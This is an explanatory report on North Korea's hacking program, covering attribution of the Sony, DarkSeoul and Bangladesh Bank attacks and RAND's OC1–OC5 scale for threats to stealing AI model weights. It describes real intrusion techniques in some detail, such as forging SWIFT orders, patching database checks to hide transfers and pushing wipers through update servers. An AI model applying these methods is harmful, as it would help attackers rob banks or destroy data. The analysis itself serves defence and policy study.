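# The growth of North Korea's cyber program, from DarkSeoul to billion-dollar thefts, and whether it could reach the top tier in time to steal frontier AI weights

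## Who the hackers are, how attacks are traced to them, and what "top tier" means

North Korea uses its cyber program to spy, punish its enemies and raise money. In 2013 its hackers disabled tens of thousands of computers in South Korea, and in 2014 they disabled thousands more at the film studio Sony Pictures. In 2016 they took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and in 2017 they released WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked computers around the world and demanded payment. Since then they have mostly stolen cryptocurrency. The FBI says they stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026.

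That growth is the basis for the claim that North Korea will soon be able to mount top-tier hacking operations, while the most advanced AI models are still worth stealing. The claim assumes that North Korea really carried out the attacks and that "top tier" has a definite meaning, and both assumptions need some explaining.

### The units and their people

Most of North Korea's known hacking units belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence agency, which the government created in 2009 by merging older spying and commando organisations. Outsiders have no reliable chart of how the agency's offices fit together. In a 2020 manual on North Korean tactics, US Army analysts put a cyber unit named Bureau 121 at more than 6,000 people. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions in 2019, it placed the best-known hackers in the Reconnaissance General Bureau's 110th Research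 Center. That is apparently the office that American prosecutors call Lab 110. In a 2018 press release, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged...*, the U.S. Department of Justice described it as a component of military intelligence.

Estimates of the hackers' funding are no firmer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, repeats an allegation that cyber operations take 10 to 20 percent of North Korea's military budget, or roughly $400 million to $800 million. The figure goes back to a 2015 BBC story about a defector's warnings, which is thin support for such a widely quoted number.

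The names of hacking groups in news reports are mostly labels that outsiders invented. When a security company finds similar tools in several break-ins, it gives that cluster a name. Another company names a slightly different cluster, and governments then adopt these names or add their own. The labels overlap because the units appear to share tools and people, and because each observer sees only some of the victims.

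| Name | What it usually refers to | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus Group | North Korean state hackers as a whole, or the units behind Sony, the bank thefts and WannaCry | In the broad sense it takes in most of the names below |
| APT38 | Hackers who steal money, first from banks and later in cryptocurrency | Close to "Bluenoroff", a name for the financial branch of Lazarus |
| TraderTraitor | The FBI's name for the activity behind the largest cryptocurrency thefts | Reporters often write "Lazarus" for the same thefts |
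| Andariel | Spying on military and defence targets, especially South Korean ones, with some theft and extortion | The US Treasury treats it as a branch of Lazarus |
| Kimsuky | Spying on officials, scholars and journalists who deal with Korea, mainly through deceptive email | Usually counted apart from Lazarus, though under the same Bureau |

The FBI blamed "Lazarus Group and APT38" together for the 2022 theft from the Ronin cryptocurrency network, so even official usage does not separate the two labels.

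*Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting American charges against the programmer Park Jin Hyok, gives the closest public view of an individual operator. Defectors describe a system that picks out children with a gift for mathematics, trains them at special schools and sends the best to a few universities in Pyongyang. Park's career is at least consistent with that. According to a résumé that his manager emailed to a client in January 2011, Park was born in 1984, graduated from Kim Chaek University of Technology, a prestigious school in the capital, wrote software in Visual C++, Java and several web languages, and knew English and Chinese. He worked for Chosun Expo, nominally a trading and software company, which Shields describes as a government front that earned foreign currency for Lab 110.

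Chosun Expo posted Park to Dalian, a Chinese port city in a province that borders North Korea, from about late 2010 until late 2013 or early 2014. The team there did ordinary programming for paying customers, some of whom knew they were hiring North Koreans. A witness who had dealt with the company told the FBI that some employees in China kept only a very small part of their pay and sent the rest to the state, and that a political minder watched them alongside their manager.

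Money is one reason to station such people abroad, and internet access is another. At home, only officials, a privileged few, some students and foreign visitors can reach the open internet, and they are closely watched. A foreign connection also draws less attention than one from Pyongyang. But the hackers do not work only from China. Park seems to have gone home before the attack on Sony, and Shields places other members of the group in North Korea at some times and elsewhere in Asia at others.

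North Korea also sends abroad much larger numbers of IT workers whose main job is to earn wages. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice quoted a Treasury finding that such workers hide behind front companies, aliases and people from third countries. Most of these workers are not hackers, but Park's years in Dalian show that one company could employ both hackers and ordinary IT workers, and that one person could do both jobs.

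### How investigators trace an attack

Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack, relies on the mistakes and habits that attackers reveal over years. The complaint against Park, which prosecutors filed in June 2018 and made public that September, is still the best worked example. In it, prosecutors link the Sony, Bangladesh Bank and WannaCry attacks to one group, then try to link Park to that group. The FBI used about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and about 85 formal requests to foreign governments.

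Investigators began with the numerical internet addresses the hackers logged in from, which companies such as Google and Facebook record at each login. North Korea has only 1,024 addresses of its own, along with a small block registered to a Chinese company. Shields found hacking activity coming consistently from four of the 1,024 between early 2014 and the end of 2015. In late March 2016 the activity on all four moved to four new addresses, each higher than the old one by a set number, which suggests that a single office had renumbered its network. One of the addresses was used for both hacking and the staff's personal email.

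The hackers usually hid these addresses by paying for proxy services, which relay traffic so that a website records only the relay's address, and by routing connections through other people's hacked computers. But they sometimes logged in directly, and a single direct login was enough to connect an account to Pyongyang.

Investigators then followed the accounts the hackers shared. One Gmail account, whose calendar was set to Pyongyang time, belonged to a persona named "Kim Hyon Woo". Its users registered a Facebook profile with it and sent malicious files, disguised as leaked celebrity photographs, to people connected with *The Interview*, the Sony comedy about North Korea's leader. On 6 September 2014 Facebook emailed that Gmail account a routine security alert. Six hours later the hackers tested a near copy of the alert by sending it to the same account from another one opened on the same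 device. The copy was addressed to one of the film's actors, and its login button led to a site unrelated to Facebook. Shields counted at least three accounts, linked to this one by registration or a shared device, whose users targeted several victims, including Sony and Bangladesh Bank.

Shared infrastructure also linked the attacks. A worm named Brambul, which had circulated since at least 2009, broke into computers by guessing passwords and emailed the ones that worked to a few Gmail accounts. In April 2015 one of those accounts received the login for a computer in Saudi Arabia. In August the hackers used that computer to open an email account, then used the account to send numerous banks in Bangladesh messages virtually identical to those Bangladesh Bank received that month. The security company Symantec found that the computer's internet address also controlled a family of malware the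 attackers had used at Sony and, in 2017, the program that spread an early version of WannaCry. On its own this evidence is suggestive at most, because other intruders could have guessed the computer's password too.

Code is harder to explain away, and here the argument goes link by link:

- An early WannaCry sample and a sample of NESTEGG, a backdoor family that the hackers also installed at Bangladesh Bank, contained the same routine for disguising traffic. It imitated the opening message of an encrypted web connection by drawing 12, 18, 24, 30 or 36 codes at random from a fixed list of 75.
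- That NESTEGG sample and a file named msoutc.exe looked up internet addresses in the same idiosyncratic way.
- The file msoutc.exe erased its traces with a routine nearly identical to one in the Bangladesh Bank malware: overwrite the file with random data, rename it with random lower-case letters, delete it.
- The same file shared its underlying framework with copies of Brambul from Sony's network.

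The weak spot in this evidence is msoutc.exe, which an unidentified person uploaded to a public malware database in March 2016. Shields also cites a more direct connection. The list of 75 codes appeared in three samples of another backdoor from the Sony attack, though the program never used it. Most likely, the programmers built all these tools from one private library and accidentally left pieces of it behind. An outsider could hardly have produced the same result by copying the finished programs, because translating source code into machine code rearranges it, and even small insertions into a finished program tend to break it.

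Investigators still had to connect the false persona to accounts in Park's own name. The "Kim Hyon Woo" Gmail account had stored a password-protected file online, and the only other account with access to it was one that Park had used for Chosun Expo. The Chosun Expo account requested read receipts from just two addresses, the persona's and one registered to "Jin Hyok Park". In September 2012, someone sent an email headed "From Jin Hyok" through one of the proxy services that the hackers used for their operations.

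### What such evidence can prove

The strongest part of the case is that one group carried out the three attacks. Login records, shared machines and shared code are different kinds of evidence from different places, and they all support that conclusion. Some researchers at the security company Kaspersky suggested that somebody might have planted the reused code in WannaCry to frame North Korea. A forger would have had to obtain unpublished source code and fake years of logins in the records of American companies. Several smaller clues are weak, and Shields concedes this about one of them, the use of a 1998 version of Visual C++ that some programmers still like. Korean fonts and a clock set to Korean time fit South Korea as well as North Korea.

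The claim that the group works for the North Korean state is a good inference from the Pyongyang logins, the government's tight control of internet access, and Chosun Expo's ties to Lab 110. Shields relies partly on a foreign agency and a cooperating witness for evidence of those ties. The complaint does not identify who gave the orders.

The case against Park personally is weaker. Several people shared the accounts, including a man who presented himself as a North Korean diplomat and used one of the main hacking accounts to discuss commodity shipments. Shields says only that Park was "Kim Hyon Woo" or one of the people with access to that persona's accounts, and does not say which part of any attack Park carried out. An arrest warrant requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than conviction requires. No trial has tested the evidence, and outsiders cannot inspect the login records.

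North Korea denies the charges. About a week after the announcement, its government said that Park did not exist. That is hard to reconcile with the résumé, photograph and passport number in the FBI's files.

### Model weights and RAND's scale

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the training process sets by adjusting them over huge amounts of data. The computing to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training and its cost. According to Nevo and colleagues, the thief then needs only knowledge of the model's design, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which they estimated in 2024 would cost well under a cent per thousand words. A state might want the weights to save money and years of research,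 or to use the model for purposes that its developer would block, since the developer cannot monitor or switch off a stolen copy.

Nevo and colleagues sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, to work out what protection such files need. Each category is defined by a rough comparison with a team with a given size, budget and amount of time.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Resources at the start | Examples |
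|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with some professional security knowledge | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; scattershot attacks by better hackers |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers; no access to the target | Individual professionals; strong groups on low-priority jobs |
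| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access to the target; an insider already has access | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, with experience in hacking, human spying, physical operations and more | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
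| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades, plus the same kinds of state help | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

"Top tier" means OC5.

The categories grade operations rather than countries or groups, so one country or group can appear in several rows. Nevo and colleagues put even capable hacker groups in OC2 when they attack at random. By their estimate, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations fall in OC5. The useful question about a country is therefore whether it could mount a single OC5 operation against a target it cared about enough.

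The boundaries between levels are also less sharp than the round numbers suggest. Nevo and colleagues call them thresholds along a continuum, and they treat the titles as examples, with the definitions taking precedence. An operation with 300 people and $50 million would exceed the OC4 benchmark but fall far short of the OC5 one. The numbers come from consultation with experts, not from measurement, and the experts disagreed most about what the strongest attackers can do. RAND used the scale again in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report on protecting the know-how behind AI models, which also sets its security levels against five levels of operational capacity.

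Nevo and colleagues also score individual methods of attack, which helps show how the upper rows differ. Each score is a rough chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company. Tricking employees gets the highest score, above 80 percent, at OC3, OC4 and OC5 alike, so a record of successful deception, however lucrative, is poor evidence for placing an operation above OC3. Planting a spy among job applicants scores under 20 percent at OC3, 40 to 60 percent at OC4 and above 80 percent at OC5. Reaching into a network with no outside connection scores 20 to 40 percent at OC3 and OC4, and 60 to 80 percent at OC5. The OC5 definition also includes a budget of more than a billion dollars. Stolen money can cover that, but it cannot quickly buy decades of accumulated access or skills that nobody sells.

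## Disruptive attacks from DarkSeoul to Sony Pictures, 2009 to 2014

The first big cyberattacks that South Korea blamed on the North were distributed denial-of-service attacks, which send a website so many requests that ordinary visitors cannot get through. The attackers do not break into the site. Around the Fourth of July in 2009, tens of thousands of hijacked computers, most of them in South Korea, began flooding American and South Korean websites with requests. The targets included the White House, the New York Stock Exchange, Amazon and the South Korean president's office, and some sites were unreliable for days.

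The attack was technically crude. The attackers reused code from Mydoom, a five-year-old worm, and one network-security manager put the traffic at about 23 megabits a second, which many home connections can now exceed. South Korea's intelligence service estimated that the attackers controlled 20,000 machines, while *Ten Days of Rain* (2011), a study by the American security company McAfee, puts the number at more than 150,000. About a week in, the attackers sent the hijacked machines an update that deleted their owners' documents and overwrote the master boot record, the part of a disk that a computer reads to start up. That October the intelligence service blamed North Korea, citing an internet address that it said the North's telecommunications ministry rented from China. Some outside experts doubted this, and one suspected the attack came from Britain.

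A second flood began on 4 March 2011, against 40 websites, 14 of which had also been targets in 2009. This time the attackers gave orders through two layers of control servers spread over more than a dozen countries, so the network could survive the loss of servers in the outer layer. They also encrypted parts of the code in several different ways to slow down anyone studying it. After ten days at most, the program destroyed the computer it was running on. McAfee could not see why anyone would build such a durable network and then destroy it. Its best guess was that North Korea or its sympathisers were testing how fast the South would respond. The routine that chose which files to destroy contained copy-and-paste errors, and other mistakes suggested that several programmers had worked on the code without understanding all of it.

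In April 2011 hackers deleted data on 273 of the 587 servers at Nonghyup, a large South Korean agricultural cooperative bank. Customers went without cash machines and online banking for days. South Korean prosecutors said the hackers had infected a laptop belonging to a contractor's employee the previous September, watched it for seven months, and then used it to send the deletion commands. The prosecutors blamed North Korea, pointing to similarities with the two earlier traffic floods, but the public could not check most of their evidence.

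### DarkSeoul, 20 March 2013

In the attack known as DarkSeoul, computers stopped working at about two in the afternoon on 20 March 2013 at South Korea's three main news broadcasters, KBS, MBC and YTN, and at three banks, Shinhan, Nonghyup and Jeju. The computers could not restart because the data they needed to boot was gone from their disks. The broadcasters stayed on air, but their journalists could not log on to the news systems, and bank customers lost access to cash machines, payment terminals and mobile banking. Woori Bank also reported an attack, apparently without damage.

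The hackers used a simple wiper, a program that destroys the data on a computer. Dell SecureWorks' *Wiper Malware Threat Analysis*, from the days after the attack, describes three versions. Each tried to shut down two antivirus programs that are common in South Korea, overwrote the boot record and much of the disk with a repeated word, and restarted the machine, which then could not load Windows. One version waited until 14:00 on 20 March. A companion program searched each Windows computer for saved administrator passwords to the organisation's Unix servers and used any it found to copy a second wiper onto those servers. The companion program's file has a time stamp of 13:07 that day, less than an hour before the attack, although a programmer can forge such a stamp.

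None of this code could spread across a network by itself, so the hackers used the victims' own update servers to reach thousands of machines at once. Large organisations run a central server that installs software updates on every computer, and the computers accept whatever the server sends. AhnLab, South Korea's biggest antivirus company, sold such a system to several of the victims. The Register (2013) reported that, according to AhnLab, the attackers had logged in to these servers with stolen user names and passwords. AhnLab had an interest in that account, since it implied that the product itself was sound, but the investigators agreed on the main point. The hackers sent out the wiper as if it were a routine update, so no employee had to click on anything.

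The hackers probably used more than one route into the networks. *Tracing the Lineage of DarkSeoul* (Martin, 2015), a case study for a security-training institute, notes that some victims received deceptive emails the day before the attack, and that McAfee found a remote-access program on several of their systems. The program was compiled on 26 January, which would have given the hackers up to seven weeks to explore the networks and find the passwords.

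South Korean officials first counted about 30,000 disabled machines and later 48,000, according to CBS News' *South Korea says North Korea behind computer crash in March*. The country's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, reported in *FSC Response to Cyberattack on Bank Servers* (2013) that all the banks had restored their operations by eleven the next morning, except for some Nonghyup branches. Three weeks later, however, officials said that the attack had disrupted the banks for two to five days. Both could be true if the banks reopened their counters before they had restored all their internal systems. The broadcasters' staff were locked out for several days.

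Two previously unknown groups, the "Whois Team" and the "NewRomanic Cyber Army Team", claimed responsibility. The second boasted of stealing millions of personal records and signed its message with the names of Roman infantry lines, hastati and principes. The wipers had written misspelled versions of the same words across the disks, so whoever wrote the message knew the code. Martin argues that both groups were invented, since neither had a history or any grievance against the victims, and neither appeared again.

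The government first announced that it had traced the attack to an address in China, but the address turned out to belong to a victim's internal network. On 10 April it presented a stronger, fuller case. Investigators had found 76 malicious programs, 30 of them reused from earlier attacks that they blamed on the North, and had traced 13 of the internet addresses to North Korea. According to a report in GPS Daily, the hackers had relayed their traffic through 49 points, 22 of which they had used in past attacks. Officials blamed the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which they said had spent at least eight months preparing.

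Seoul published its conclusions but little of the raw evidence. Unit 42, the research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, later wrote that no strong evidence of North Korean involvement in the attack had appeared beyond the Chinese address. That understates what Seoul announced, but outsiders could check little of it for themselves. Much of the better evidence came later, from the Sony investigation.

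### Operation Troy

McAfee's researchers started from the remote-control program, in which the programmer had left the name of the source code folder, "Make_Troy". They found similar folder names in older malware in McAfee's collection and called the whole campaign Operation Troy. According to Martin, they connected the versions through two features that the programs shared from 2010 to 2012. The programs contained the same internal label, a string of 30-odd characters that had no reason to appear in unrelated software, and they encrypted stolen files with the same password.

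These older programs were for spying. *Studies*, an Associated Press report on the research (Mendoza, 2013), describes how they searched infected computers for dozens of Korean military terms, such as "U.S. Army", "Joint Chiefs of Staff" and the name of an annual American and South Korean exercise, and sent copies of matching documents to the attackers. In 2009 the hackers planted one version on a social media site for military personnel in South Korea. Simon Choi, a South Korean researcher working separately, found versions of the code from as early as 2007. The wiper and the spying tools were different programs, but Choi and McAfee's Ryan Sherstobitoff thought the same people had written both.

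The attackers who wiped the banks' computers had apparently spent years trying to read military files, but the public saw only the wiping. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attack on South Korean targets part of a larger cyber-espionage campaign* quotes McAfee as saying that the attackers had also been trying to plant a wiper on their targets since 2009. That fits the July 2009 update that destroyed the hijacked machines.

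It is unknown whether the spying worked. South Korea's defence ministry said the hackers could not have taken classified files, because it keeps them on computers with no internet connection. Sherstobitoff replied that a determined attacker could still reach those computers, but did not know whether anyone had. Doing so would have shown real skill, since RAND estimates that even most OC4 operations would fail at it. There is no public evidence that these hackers succeeded.

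The hackers got in by sending deceptive emails and hijacked about a dozen obscure Korean websites to collect what they stole. Help Net Security's *Dissecting operation Troy* summarises McAfee's view that most of the malware used rather old techniques. Early versions had the address of a single control server written into the program, so each new server required a new version, and the attackers lost access to their infected machines if the server's owner noticed the intrusion. The programmers kept that design until early 2013, yet the operation stayed hidden for years.

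### Sony Pictures, November 2014

In *The Interview*, the CIA recruits two television journalists to kill Kim Jong Un. In June 2014, months before the film's release, North Korea's foreign ministry called it an act of war and promised a merciless response, but Sony went ahead with the film.

The hackers got in by sending a series of deceptive emails like the fake Facebook alert that Shields traced. David Sanger and Martin Fackler reported in The New York Times (January 2015) that investigators believed the hackers had stolen an administrator's login by mid-September, then spent two months mapping the network and deciding what to take and what to destroy. The attacks on Nonghyup and the DarkSeoul victims had followed much the same sequence, in which the hackers gained one foothold, stole a password with broad access, explored quietly for weeks, and then deleted data en masse.

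On 21 November 2014 several Sony Pictures executives received an email in broken English that demanded "monetary compensation" and threatened the company if it did not pay. On 24 November employees across the studio saw a red skeleton on their screens, with a message from the "Guardians of Peace". The wiper carried a built-in list of Sony's computers along with working user names and passwords, and it erased data using a commercial disk-access driver. Peter Elkind reported in Fortune in 2015 that it wiped 3,262 of the company's 6,797 personal computers and 837 of its 1,555 servers. Employees went back to paper, fax machines and old phones for weeks.

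The theft did at least as much harm. Over the following weeks the hackers posted online five films, four of them unreleased, along with salary lists, around 47,000 Social Security numbers and the private email of senior executives. Journalists spent December reporting on the gossip in the emails. DarkSeoul's hackers had boasted about stolen data but done little with it, whereas the Sony hackers released it in batches, so that the story stayed in the news.

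The hackers did not mention the film publicly until 8 December, when they told Sony to stop showing "the movie of terrorism". On 16 December they warned people to stay away from cinemas that screened it and told them to remember 11 September 2001. The large American cinema chains pulled out, and the next day Sony cancelled the Christmas release. After President Obama publicly called this a mistake, Sony released the film online and in about 300 mostly independent cinemas, and no attacks on cinemas followed.

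### The dispute over who attacked Sony

The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December, less than four weeks after the attack. As evidence, it said that parts of the wiper resembled malware North Korean hackers had used before, that internet addresses written into the wiper had communicated with known North Korean ones, and that the tools were similar to those used in DarkSeoul.

Several security researchers found the FBI's case thin, with some reason, given the published evidence. Hackers copy and trade code, so similar code did not prove that the same people wrote it. Marc Rogers, then at the internet company CloudFlare, argued that the addresses in the malware belonged to relays anyone could use, and that its built-in passwords and file paths suggested an insider's knowledge of Sony. The hackers' first message asked for money and did not mention the film, so they may have taken up the film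 only after reporters did. Kurt Stammberger of the security company Norse said his firm's research pointed to a group that included a laid-off Sony employee. The firm Taia Global judged from the language errors in the hackers' messages that the writers were more likely to be native speakers of Russian than of Korean. Part of the FBI's case was also circular, because it relied on North Korea's responsibility for DarkSeoul, which Seoul had asserted without publishing its evidence.

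In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, offered evidence that was harder to explain away. He said the Guardians of Peace had usually hidden behind relays but had forgotten to several times, sending emails and posting messages directly from IP addresses that only North Koreans used. The same month Sanger and Fackler reported that the US National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which would explain both the government's confidence and its reluctance to publish its evidence. Nobody outside the government could check either claim at the time.

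In February 2016 a group of security companies led by Novetta independently linked the Sony malware to a large family of tools going back to 2009, and Kaspersky Lab's *Lazarus Under the Hood* attributes Sony, Operation Troy and DarkSeoul to the same group. These code links show that one long-lived team was at work, which weakens the theory that an angry ex-employee attacked Sony, but they do not show which country the team worked for. The 2018 complaint against Park tied the team to North Korea with the Pyongyang login records.

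Shields's evidence also answered the sceptics' strongest argument, the one about the film, because the fake Facebook alert came two months before the hackers demanded money and long before reporters connected the attack with the film. Shields found that the hackers had also targeted AMC, a cinema chain due to show it, and a British company planning a drama about a nuclear scientist held prisoner in North Korea. A former employee with a grudge had no reason to attack the British company. An insider could still have helped, but nobody has identified one, and the evidence now points strongly to North Korea.

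### What observers made of the hackers' skill

The specialists who analyzed DarkSeoul were mostly unimpressed. *South Korean Malware Attack* (2013), a short analysis for the US government's computer emergency team (US-CERT), describes the design as "low sophistication – high damage". *Analysis of the 2013.3.20 South Korea APT Attack* (2013) reports that various components were not new and that earlier attacks on South Korea had used more advanced techniques. In CISAC's *More Shots Fired on the Cyber Front*, Stanford researcher Tim Junio concluded that attackers with little capability can do major damage without the skill that went into Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

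Others rated the hackers higher, generally because they were looking at the whole campaign. James Lewis, a security scholar in Washington who used to joke that North Korea could hardly have a cyber army without electricity, told Mendoza that the operation was far more skilful and had gone on much longer than people had thought. Boo's *An Assessment of North Korean Cyber Threats* calls the attacks on South Korea and the United States "very sophisticated". After the Sony attack, an FBI official told the Senate that the malware would probably have got past 90 percent of the defences in private industry, and Kevin Mandia, whose company Sony had hired to investigate, called the crime unparalleled. Sony had reason to welcome that description because its own defences were poor, and the leaked files included lists of passwords in plain text.

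Martin gives the most useful answer to this disagreement by pointing out that an attacker who wants to destroy many ordinary computers does not need refined tools, just as an army shelling a wide area does not need special forces. The simple code is therefore weak evidence of the limits of the hackers' skill. But the attacks are not evidence of greater skill either, because they required only patience, organisation and stolen passwords. The public record from these years contains no clear case in which the hackers needed a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers, that they had found themselves. By RAND's benchmarks, months of preparation by a small, experienced team against poorly defended companies looks like OC3, perhaps edging towards OC4 because the team had state backing.

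The attacks also made no money, as far as anyone has shown. There is no sign that Sony paid the people who wrote to its executives. In 2011 and 2013 the hackers had enough control inside South Korean banks to erase servers, but as far as the banks and regulators could tell, they took nothing from the accounts. In 2015 they began breaking into banks to rob them.

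## Thefts from banks through the SWIFT network, 2015 to 2018

A bank that wants to pay someone abroad in dollars usually keeps a dollar account at a second bank, often in New York, and sends that bank an instruction to pay. Most such instructions travel through SWIFT, a messaging network owned by the banks that use it. SWIFT does not hold or move money. The second bank deducts the sum from the sending bank's account and passes it on, sometimes through other banks, to the account named in the message.

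The New York bank acts on the message because SWIFT confirms that it came from the sending bank's own system. That system accepts orders from anyone with a valid operator's user name and password, and nobody further along can tell who entered an order. Hackers who take over a bank's SWIFT computer and steal an operator's password can therefore send a valid order without attacking SWIFT's central network or breaking its encryption. Shields calls such orders real but fraudulent, because the bank's computers created and authenticated them but nobody at the bank approved them.

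The hackers also had to learn how banks pay one another. Late in 2015, someone using an account with logins from a North Korean IP address looked up the codes that identify a Vietnamese bank and the foreign bank that would relay one of its payments. The same person visited an online SWIFT user guide. In December the hackers tried to rob the Vietnamese bank.

### Bangladesh Bank, February 2016

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, keeps part of the national reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The hackers began researching banks in Bangladesh on 7 October 2014, about seven weeks before they wiped Sony's computers. On 29 January 2015 they sent ten emails to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank, posing as a job applicant named Rasel Ahlam and including a link to a supposed résumé. They sent the same message to ten recipients in February, and at least three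 of the bank's computers tried to download the linked file.

By March the hackers had a backdoor on the network, a program that lets an intruder return, and it disguised its traffic as encrypted web browsing. In May somebody used fake identities to open the accounts in the Philippines that would receive the money. Little is public about the rest of that year, apart from another round of emails in August. On 20 January 2016 the hackers installed NESTEGG, a backdoor that runs only in a computer's memory and so leaves little evidence on the disk. Nine days later they reached the computer that ran the bank's SWIFT software and tried at least four times to log in. In one attempt they used the name of a South American currency exchange that they were also breaking into, apparently because they had mixed up the two jobs.

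On Thursday 4 February, the hackers sent the New York Fed 35 payment orders worth about $951 million. Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday, New York's is Saturday and Sunday, and Monday 8 February was a Lunar New Year holiday in the Philippines. Banks in at least one of the three countries would therefore be closed on each of the next four days, and staff in Dhaka and New York would have few working hours in common.

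The hackers also had to hide the theft from the staff in Dhaka. The bank's SWIFT software stored every message in a database and printed the confirmations that came back from other banks, so they had to falsify both the database and the printouts. BAE Systems (2016), a British defence and security company, found their program for doing this in a public malware collection, where a user in Bangladesh had uploaded it.

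The program first bypassed a check in the database software. It replaced the two-byte instruction that made the software jump to an error when the check failed with two bytes that do nothing, so the software treated every failure as a success. The program could then search the messages for the references of the hackers' transfers and delete the matching records. It also changed the balances in incoming statements to conceal the missing money, intercepted confirmations on their way to the printer and sent altered copies instead. Every hour it reported to the hackers whether anyone had logged on to SWIFT. It was set to run until 6 a.m. on 6 February.

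BAE Systems concluded that the programmers knew SWIFT's software well. If the time stamps are genuine, they built the main component on 5 February, after the first payment orders had gone out.

The concealment worked badly in the end because the printer stopped. *The Lazarus heist*, White and Lee's account for the BBC, begins with staff who took the breakdown for an everyday fault. When they got the printer working again, they found queries from the New York Fed about payments they knew nothing about, but by then it was the weekend in New York.

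### Where the $951 million went

The New York Fed at first rejected all 35 orders because the hackers had formatted them incorrectly, according to iTnews' *NY Fed rejected cyber-heist transfer before moving $111m* (the headline figure is in Australian dollars). The hackers corrected and resent them, and the Fed paid five and held the other 30, which it had questions about.

Part of the reason was luck. The hackers had directed most of the money to a branch of the Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) on Jupiter Street, in Manila's business district. Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. People familiar with the case told the Reuters reporters Das and Spicer that the match made the Fed look more closely at the orders.

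The hackers sent the fifth payment, of $20 million, to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, but misspelled "foundation" as "fundation". According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, Deutsche Bank, which was relaying the money, and the Sri Lankan bank both asked Bangladesh Bank about the payment. Bangladesh Bank cancelled it, and the Sri Lankan bank sent the money back.

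| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Orders the hackers sent | 951 |
| Orders the New York Fed held | −850 |
| Money the Fed paid out | 101 |
| Money the Sri Lankan bank returned | −20 |
| Money that reached false-name accounts in Manila (6 + 30 + 20 + 25) | 81 |

The hackers thus got 8.5 percent of what they had asked for.

Bangladesh Bank asked every bank on the route to stop the payments. Financial Advisor, an American trade magazine, counts six banks, including the Fed. The request was waiting when RCBC reopened on Tuesday 9 February, but its Jupiter Street branch still let the account holders withdraw the money. A Philippine court later convicted the branch manager of money laundering.

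A money-changing business converted much of the cash into pesos, which then went to casinos and to junket operators, who bring wealthy gamblers to casinos. Philippine law did not yet require casinos to report large or suspicious transactions, so a launderer could buy chips, play for a while, cash the chips in and leave with money that had no paper trail. Philippine authorities recovered about $15 million from one junket operator, but Shields wrote in 2018 that most of the $81 million was still missing.

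Bangladesh Bank and the Fed blamed each other. In an internal document that Fortune (2016) described, Bangladesh Bank called the five payments "a major lapse" by the Fed and considered suing. The Fed said SWIFT had fully authenticated the orders, according to Fortune's *Here's How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016). In May 2016, Fortune reported that Richard Dzina, a Fed executive, had told a conference that staff "acted properly" because the thieves held valid credentials.

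Dzina was right about the credentials, but they showed only that the orders came from Bangladesh Bank's system. A central bank rarely sends tens of millions of dollars to private individuals at a single branch, and the Fed had rejected the same orders a few hours earlier. It had doubts about 30 similar orders and could have asked about these too.

If the Fed had paid every order, a large part of the money would probably still have been in Manila when the banks reopened, because the launderers had four accounts at one branch and a few days before RCBC was sure to act on the stop request. White and Lee call it a fluke that the hackers did not get nearly the whole sum, which is fair as to the Fed's part but assumes that the launderers could have handled ten times as much.

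### The other bank thefts

The hackers tried the same thing elsewhere, before and after Bangladesh.

| Bank | Date | Sum tried | Sum taken | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banco del Austro, Ecuador | January 2015 | About $12 million | Most of it | False SWIFT orders; North Korea's role unconfirmed |
| TPBank, Vietnam | December 2015 | About $7 million | None, according to the bank | False SWIFT orders; an altered PDF reader to hide them |
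| Bangladesh Bank | February 2016 | $951 million | $81 million | False SWIFT orders; altered database and printouts |
| Unnamed bank in Africa | July 2016 | $104 million | None in the end | False SWIFT orders; receiving banks in Asia returned the money |
| Far Eastern International Bank, Taiwan | October 2017 | $60 million | About $0.5 million | False SWIFT orders; ransomware as a distraction |
| Bancomext, Mexico | January 2018 | $110 million | None | False SWIFT orders to South Korea; malware on more than 400 computers |
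| Banco de Chile | May 2018 | About $10 million | About $10 million | False SWIFT orders; a wiper on thousands of machines |
| Cosmos Bank, India | August 2018 | About $13.5 million | Most of it | Cash machines, then false SWIFT orders |
| BankIslami, Pakistan | October 2018 | $6.1 million | $6.1 million, according to prosecutors | Cash machines |
| Unnamed bank in Malta | February 2019 | About $14 million | Unclear | False SWIFT orders to four countries |

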